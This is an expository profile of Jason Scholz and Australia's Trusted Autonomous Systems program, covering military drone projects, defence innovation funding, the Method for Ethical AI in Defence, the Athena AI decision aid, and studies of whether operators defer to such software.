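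Scholz told Laird that a balloon could fly at 50,000 to 70,000 feet, above crewed aircraft, which would largely remove the need to detect and avoid other traffic. It could stay up for a few days to weeks. He said it would cost a few thousand dollars and might fly six times, and that a crew could launch it within hours, whereas a small satellite takes months. A commander could also send it somewhere too dangerous to risk expensive equipment. If a balloon cost A$6,000 and flew six times, the balloon itself would cost A$1,000 per flight, with the sensors, gas, launch crew and recovery extra.

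In wind, a balloon with no steering cannot stay above a fire or a ship, and a camera hanging beneath it swings. TAS therefore opened a competition, the High Altitude Pseudo Satellite Challenge, to Australian businesses and research organisations. The aim was a cheap craft that could hold its position, keep its payload steady and stay up for a long time.

The competition produced work on automatic station-keeping and flight control, and a new airship design. It "concluded with an initial test flight", according to Defence Connect. The profile doesn't give the flight's altitude, duration or cost, or mention a customer. A first flight is a respectable result for high-risk research, but it is far from the service Scholz had described, and an airship that can hold its position against the wind is unlikely to cost a few thousand dollars.

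Other projects got further. Consunet, a small company, used machine learning to plan which radio frequencies a force should use when an enemy is jamming some and friendly units are crowding others. Lockheed Martin is building that software into AIR 6500, a large program to manage Australia's air defences. Athena AI attracted several million dollars in investment and military orders in Australia and allied countries. BAE Systems spent four years on software to let several uncrewed ground vehicles work together and evade threats. Thales led work on teams of underwater and surface vessels that could clear sea mines without sending sailors into the minefield.

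These accounts come from TAS, which had an incentive to choose its best examples. Even so, the two projects with the clearest customers, Consunet's and Athena's, both made software that fits into systems other people build. A small company can sell such software without first persuading a navy or air force to buy a new kind of vehicle.

### "Smart, small and many"

Australia has a small number of powerful crewed ships and aircraft, which Scholz described as "complex, large and few". Beyond any one project, he wanted to surround them with machines that were "smart, small and many". These would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for a commander to accept losing them.

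He also expected them to change faster. Engineers have to be careful when they alter a crewed aircraft's software because a mistake can kill the crew. With nobody on board, they could redesign a machine in simulation and download a new ability to it. Scholz told Laird that there would be no need to maintain "30 years of systems engineering documentation" for something that might fly once. Part of the motive was industrial, since small Australian firms could build small drones, whereas foreign companies design most of Australia's large platforms.

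Invented figures can illustrate the economic argument. A defender who fires a A$1 million missile at each A$20,000 drone spends far more than the attacker, even if every missile hits. The attacker loses that advantage if the defender can instead use a A$5,000 interceptor drone or jam a hundred drones at once.

In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia on trucks and attacked air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, destroying or damaging bombers that Russia no longer builds. This is close to what Scholz had in mind, with many cheap machines defeating a few that their owner can't easily replace. But the drones relied on trucks to cover the distance, and any fighting that Australia expects would probably take place across wide stretches of sea, which a small drone can't cross on its own. A machine with enough range needs more fuel or bigger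 batteries, which make it larger and more expensive, so a force can afford fewer of them.

In September 2025 the government committed A$1.7 billion to a fleet of Ghost Sharks, uncrewed submarines that the navy classes as "extra large". Ghost Shark had received money from the same federal fund as TAS. The purchase supports Scholz's view that uncrewed machines would add to the fleet, but a Ghost Shark is small only compared with a crewed submarine.

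Most of the money still goes to a few large machines. The government has estimated the cost of its planned nuclear-powered submarines at A$268–368 billion up to the mid-2050s. It gave the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA), its main program for new military technology, A$3.4 billion over ten years. Scholz had always said that small machines would "enhance not replace" the big ones, so this spending doesn't contradict him, but it is hardly the shift in emphasis he was arguing for.

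Scholz was probably too optimistic about paperwork. A drone that has flown once can still crash into a house or attack the wrong truck, and somebody has to show beforehand that this is unlikely. Glen Schafer, who succeeded him as chief executive, told Defence Connect that a lack of suitable standards for assurance and accreditation had been a challenge for TAS. The problem remained in November 2026, when Ferguson, in *Embracing autonomy in the land domain*, described a "plethora of autonomous systems on the market" and asked how to validate them and make them work together. Making small machines is no longer the main obstacle. Scholz deserves some credit for spending money on assurance and promoting common control when much of the excitement was about the drones themselves.

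### The McNeil Prize

On 2 December 2020 the Chief of Navy, Vice Admiral Michael Noonan, announced that Scholz had won that year's McNeil Prize. The Australian Naval Institute awards the prize to someone from industry or academia for an outstanding contribution to the navy's capabilities, and named it after Rear Admiral Percival McNeil, who helped design and build Australia's Bathurst-class corvettes. Lockheed Martin Australia, which led one of the first three TAS projects, sponsors the prize. The institute held the ceremony online because of COVID-19.

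The citation gives most weight to Autonomous Warrior 2018 and the international trials that led up to it. It praises Scholz for bringing together groups whose interests often differ: shipbuilders, companies that combine other firms' systems, and academic researchers. It also mentions his oversight of the mine-clearing project and calls him a strong supporter of building more medium-sized uncrewed ships, which suggests that he interpreted "small" loosely.

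The citation's boldest claim is that he had a substantial influence on the functional design of the Attack-class submarines, the Hunter-class frigates and the Arafura-class patrol vessels "well into the future". It does not name any feature of those vessels that he changed. In September 2021, nine months after the award, the government cancelled the Attack class before the shipyard had completed any boats, so whatever he contributed to the submarine never went to sea in it. The government now plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with the United States and Britain instead. In February 2024 it cut the planned number of Hunter frigates from nine to six and of Arafura vessels from twelve to six. None of these decisions reflects on Scholz's work, and ideas about combat software can be reused on other ships.

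### After the federal grant

In 2023 the government announced ASCA to replace the Next Generation Technologies Fund, which had paid for TAS, and the Defence Innovation Hub. Ministers considered the two older programs no longer fit for purpose. Defence Science and Technology Group told applicants in *Next Generation Technologies Fund* that the fund would close on 1 July but that existing contracts would continue. TAS, whose grant had not yet run out, was to continue until its planned end, according to EX2's *Defence to invest $3.4 billion in new defence accelerator*.

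ASCA's priorities included trusted autonomy, so the government was still interested in the subject, but it had changed its mind about how to pay for it. Tanya Monro, the Chief Defence Scientist, said that ASCA would not start a "mission", one of its main projects, until it had found a route to an eventual purchase. Pat Conroy, the Minister for Defence Industry, had heard critics of the Innovation Hub complain that companies often finished their work and then found that nobody had a budget to buy the result. TAS had tried to solve this problem by putting companies in charge. ASCA started with the buyer instead, which is probably the better approach because companies can't add money to the defence budget, however commercially driven they are.

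ASCA has since moved closer to the armed forces. In February 2025 Brigadier Hugh Meggitt replaced its first head, Professor Emily Hilder, and the program moved into the group run by the Vice Chief of the Defence Force, as EX2's *ASCA gets new chief and is moved into VCDF Group* reported. In January 2026 the Australian Department of Defence (2026) announced 14 ASCA contracts, worth almost A$40 million in total, for AI and other technology to help the forces make better decisions faster. Scholz had worked on that problem at DSTO two decades earlier.

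TAS was less secure. In its invitation to a March 2024 symposium, published by Defence Connect, TAS described its "future in Defence innovation" as uncertain. The grant was due to end on 30 June. The program's rules allowed an extension of up to three years, but the grant record shows only a correction to the amount, and there appears to be no public announcement of an extension.

The company survived anyway, but dropped "Defence CRC" from its legal name to become Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited, according to Queensland Government's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)*. Defence IQ's *Glen Schafer* lists Schafer as TAS's chief executive for a November conference, apparently in 2025, where he was to join panels on "affordable mass" and on ethical AI. According to an undated industry listing, AIDN's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited*, the company offers military and civilian users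 technology that lets one operator command many robots. TAS appears to be selling a version of common control, though the listing doesn't specify whether the product uses Scholz's design or who has bought it.

Scholz was still chief executive when Laird interviewed him in May 2021, but Schafer held the post by 2024. The public record does not include the date of the change or a reason for it.

He kept his academic post, and his RMIT University staff page, *Professor Jason Scholz*, still listed him as an Innovation Professor in June 2026. He already held the professorship, which Laird described as tenured, while running TAS. The page lists his research fields as machine learning, data management, applied ethics, international law and management, but not the telecommunications and signal processing in his earlier biography. He has also been an adjunct professor at UNSW Canberra, the university's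 campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The dates of that post are unclear because *Dr Jason Scholz*, an entry in the user-edited database LittleSis, links him to the campus without giving a title or a year. No other current position is on the public record.

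## Putting ethical and legal checks into practice

The two "common-good" activities at TAS, one on ethics and law and the other on assurance, dealt with problems that many companies share. Builders of drones and robot boats face many of the same questions about liability, export controls and safety approval. No single company has much reason to pay for answers that its competitors can also use.

According to Scholz's 2021 slides, the assurance activity helped companies with accreditation, looked for gaps in the approval process and worked on new standards. One product was a course for marine surveyors, who inspect vessels. The staff also worked with aviation regulators to show that drones at a Queensland test range could detect and avoid other aircraft.

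The ethics and law activity covered Article 36 reviews, the legal status of uncrewed craft and the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It also included work on AI ethics with DSTG and Plan Jericho, the air force's innovation program. The three organisations' joint report, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, came out in February 2021.

### The Method for Ethical AI in Defence

The Method grew out of a three-day workshop in Canberra in 2019, attended by 104 people from 45 organisations. Kate Devitt, who worked for both DSTG and TAS, planned it with Wing Commander Michael Gan of the air force. Participants used an online platform to propose statements about ethical AI, attach evidence and vote. From 84 proposals, the organisers kept those with at least three pieces of evidence, a high score for evidence quality, at least 12 contributors and the agreement of more than 80% of voters. After consulting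 defence officials, they arrived at 20 topics grouped into five "facets".

| Facet | Question for developers | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for the AI? | education, command |
| Governance | How do people control it? | effectiveness, integration, transparency, human factors, scope, confidence, resilience |
| Trust | How can people trust it? | sovereign capability, safety, supply chain, test and evaluation, misuse and risks, authority pathway, data subjects |
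| Law | How can forces use it lawfully? | protected symbols and surrender, de-escalation |
| Traceability | How do people record its actions? | explainability, accountability |

The 80% rule probably removed some of the hardest questions, since those are the ones people disagree about.

Developers get three tools for working through the topics:

1. **A checklist**, for the start of a project. The developers describe the military setting, the decisions the AI will support, how it will work with its operators and how they will prevent misuse. They also name the ethical frameworks they are using, the experts they have employed and their methods of testing.
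2. **A risk matrix**, which the project team keeps up to date from design through to testing. Each entry records a problem, the topic it belongs to, the planned action, a deadline, the person responsible and the current status.
3. **A Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan**, which the contractor writes for a larger program if its ethical risk is above a certain threshold. The plan sets out when the contractor will run legal and ethical tests and how it will supervise subcontractors. Defence can then use the plan to prepare for an Article 36 review.

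Suppose a team finds that its detector misses red crescents at dusk. It would record the problem under "protected symbols and surrender", decide to collect more images at dusk, and give one engineer a month to do it. The engineer can't then easily forget the problem. But the team uses the matrix to estimate the risk to the project's objectives, which differs from the risk to the people in the hospital. The matrix also doesn't specify how many missed crescents would be too many.

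The report's four authors are Devitt, Gan, Scholz and Robert Bolia, in that order. Scholz is also the fifth of six authors on the 2022 case study, which has nearly the same title, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, and describes the use of the Method on Athena AI. His co-authors on it were Tara Roberson, Simon Ng and Devitt of TAS, Stephen Bornstein of the company Athena AI, and Rain Liivoja, a law scholar at the University of Queensland. Neither publication lists each author's contribution, but both cite Scholz's work with Galliott on MinAI, so his ideas are easier to trace than his share of the writing.

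### Athena AI

Athena AI is a decision aid from a small Brisbane company of the same name. The software searches camera footage for protected symbols, non-combatants and people showing signs of surrender or injury, and warns the operator that forces may not target them. It can use infrared as well as ordinary cameras, according to an Athena AI product sheet (2023).

The operator also sees the software's confidence in each label, the probability of blast damage, and how much of each person's body is exposed. This information matters most when the target is moving, because the people and buildings that a strike would endanger keep changing as, for example, a vehicle drives through a town. The software helps the operator keep track of them, but people decide whether to attack and remain legally responsible.

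Lawyers and ethicists joined the work early. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios in which soldiers had to make difficult decisions based on limited intelligence. The team used these scenarios to plan the screen and the rules behind it. In workshops in 2019, philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then considered how to express international humanitarian law and the rules of engagement in code. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of the software's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers.

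The engineers, together with military staff and others outside engineering, also worked through the Data Ethics Canvas, a set of questions from the Open Data Institute. They used it to consider what would happen if the data were biased or the system mislabelled something. They added the risks they found to the matrix and reviewed them at every project milestone. They can trace each neural network back to its training data, its settings and its results on footage that was not used to train it.

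The confidence ratings need careful handling. Many classifiers calculate them with a formula called softmax, which turns the network's raw score *z* for each category into a share of 100%:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network trained to recognise only trucks, tanks and ambulances is shown a bus converted to carry the wounded, and gives those categories scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into 94% confidence that the bus is a truck, because the formula divides 100% among the three categories. The 2021 report warns about this problem and recommends a separate measure of whether the object belongs to any known category. The case study does not explain how Athena AI calculates its ratings, but it calls for operators to be trained to interpret them.

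Athena AI and MinAI detect much the same things, but Athena AI advises a person before an attack, whereas MinAI stops a weapon already on its way. A false alarm from Athena AI may only make the operator look again, so its designers can make it more sensitive. The operator can also question whether a red cross is genuine, which is difficult to automate in a missile. A force could sensibly use both systems, because the operator can ignore Athena AI's warning and an ambulance may arrive after the launch.

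### What the case study shows

Roberson and colleagues give a useful account of how the team worked, but little evidence that the product works. They made "improved ethical decision making" a core performance indicator from the start, but they publish no score for it, no error rates, and no comparison with operators working without the software. They expected further testing, including an independent evaluation by DSTG of how people perform with the software.

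Four of the six authors worked for TAS, which funded the research, and a fifth worked for the company that sells the product. Insiders know details that outsiders would miss, but they also have reasons to present their project as a success. Athena AI is also not an independent test of the Method, because some of the Method's tools came out of the Athena AI project.

DSTG published a second case, *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022). It applied the Method to an imagined command and control system, much like the one at Autonomous Warrior 2018, that would help one operator manage several uncrewed vehicles. Because the system was imagined, the exercise could identify ethical risks but not show whether the Method reduced them.

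### Whether operators defer to the machine

Critics worry that operators will trust software like this too much. An operator may accept a wrong label, or not check for civilians because no label has appeared. Crews could make the second mistake with MinAI too. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also describes "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly because it lets them feel less guilty if things go wrong.

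Roberson and colleagues' solution is to train operators and commanders to know when to trust the software and when to check its output. That is sensible, but the case study doesn't test whether such training works.

The same UNSW Canberra group, including Dobos and Boshuijzen-van Burken, ran an experiment in 2024 with money from an army research scheme. They describe it in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* In the experiment, 81 trainee officers each watched 12 short clips as if operating a gun remotely. In each clip a stranger approached with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels imitating Athena AI's, and some of these labels were wrong.

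Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. What the stranger was holding mattered far more. If the researchers' statistical model is an ordinary logit, their estimates for the clearer footage in one series imply that trainees chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% when it was a camera. Correct labels could therefore have improved the trainees' choices considerably, but apparently didn't.

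The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. For that same footage, correct labels could have raised or lowered a 50% chance of a good decision by about ten percentage points and still been within the margin of error. The researchers had also warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. The trainees had to tell a gun from a camera or phone, whereas Athena AI was originally meant to find protected people and objects that an operator might have overlooked.

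Still, the result is a reason to worry about operators ignoring the machine as well as obeying it. The 2021 report gives a real example from 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner because they believed they were facing a coordinated attack, even though the ship's computer showed a civilian signal.

### Voluntary checks and binding rules

No one is obliged to use the Method. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) announced its publication, but the report carries a notice that it is not an official Defence position. The assurance plan was a draft, which Defence had yet to consider for use in contracts.

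Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, object that the Method does not show developers how to turn its facets into specific requirements, or describe the wider process that would make its results repeatable. The team with the dusk problem would know which box to fill in but not what standard to meet. Topics can also conflict. Operators need some explanation of what the AI is doing, but too much overloads them, and the Method has no rule for choosing between the two.

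The workshop's organisers avoided fixed principles because participants thought that the existing sets contradicted each other and needed a clear method behind them. The Method therefore consists of questions and tools, but developers still have to find the answers. Roberson and colleagues largely agree with the critics about enforcement. They conclude that responsible innovation in defence will require mandates, for instance in purchasing and testing.

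There is a good legal argument for such mandates. Sari and Evans (2026), writing about Britain in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that companies have no duty to make their products comply with the law of armed conflict, but the state that uses those products must comply with it. A defence ministry that puts off the legal work may have to choose between an expensive redesign and the risk of breaking the law. A contract that required an assurance plan from the start would make that choice less likely.

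### Defence policy and Athena AI in 2026

The Australian government's 2024 policy on responsible AI did not apply to the defence portfolio, as InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* reported. The Australian Department of Defence introduced its own policy in March 2026. *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* requires Defence to use AI lawfully, follow five principles, and control risks in proportion to their likely consequences. The principles cover accountability, bias and harm, explainability, the effect on people, and reliability and security.

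The policy's firmest rule is that an identifiable "Accountable Officer" must answer for an AI system at every stage of its life, from research to disposal. Defence must document any transfer of this role, and nobody can pass accountability to a machine. The officer must also choose how people will supervise the system and make sure they are trained to do it. Staff working on AI in weapons must seek legal advice as early as possible about whether and when an Article 36 review is necessary.

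The policy goes further than the Method because it commits the department. Like the Method, it calls for a named person behind each decision, though it does not list the 2021 report among its related documents. It does not set a maximum error rate or a test for excessive trust in a machine. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calls it the right policy but finds a gap in the doctrine beneath it. The forces have not settled what standard a soldier must meet when AI has recommended a target, an ally owns the software and there are only seconds to decide.

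Decision aids like Athena AI fit Defence's current plans. In *From hardware to algorithms*, Veñegas describes the department as favouring systems that support human judgement over ones that replace it. Contract records collected in Stoago's *What does ATHENA ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE PTY LTD do for the Australian Government?* include Defence purchases of A$4.1 million in research services, A$2.5 million in prototype work and A$2.3 million for a software licence. These purchases are undated, but one recent entry has 2026 in its reference number, so Defence was probably still a customer this year. The records don't show whether any unit uses the software on operations.

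The company has also widened what it sells. Defence Connect's *Athena AI signs trio of purchase orders with US DOD suppliers* reports that three manufacturers that supply the American military have placed orders, and that the company is promoting "aided target recognition" for drones. Queensland Government's *Athena AI* also lists target acquisition as a use of the product.

Much of the same software could be used both to warn forces about hospitals and to help them find targets. The argument that a faulty MinAI can't start an attack does not apply to finding targets, because an operator who trusts a wrong label may kill someone. The 2022 case study examined only the protective use.
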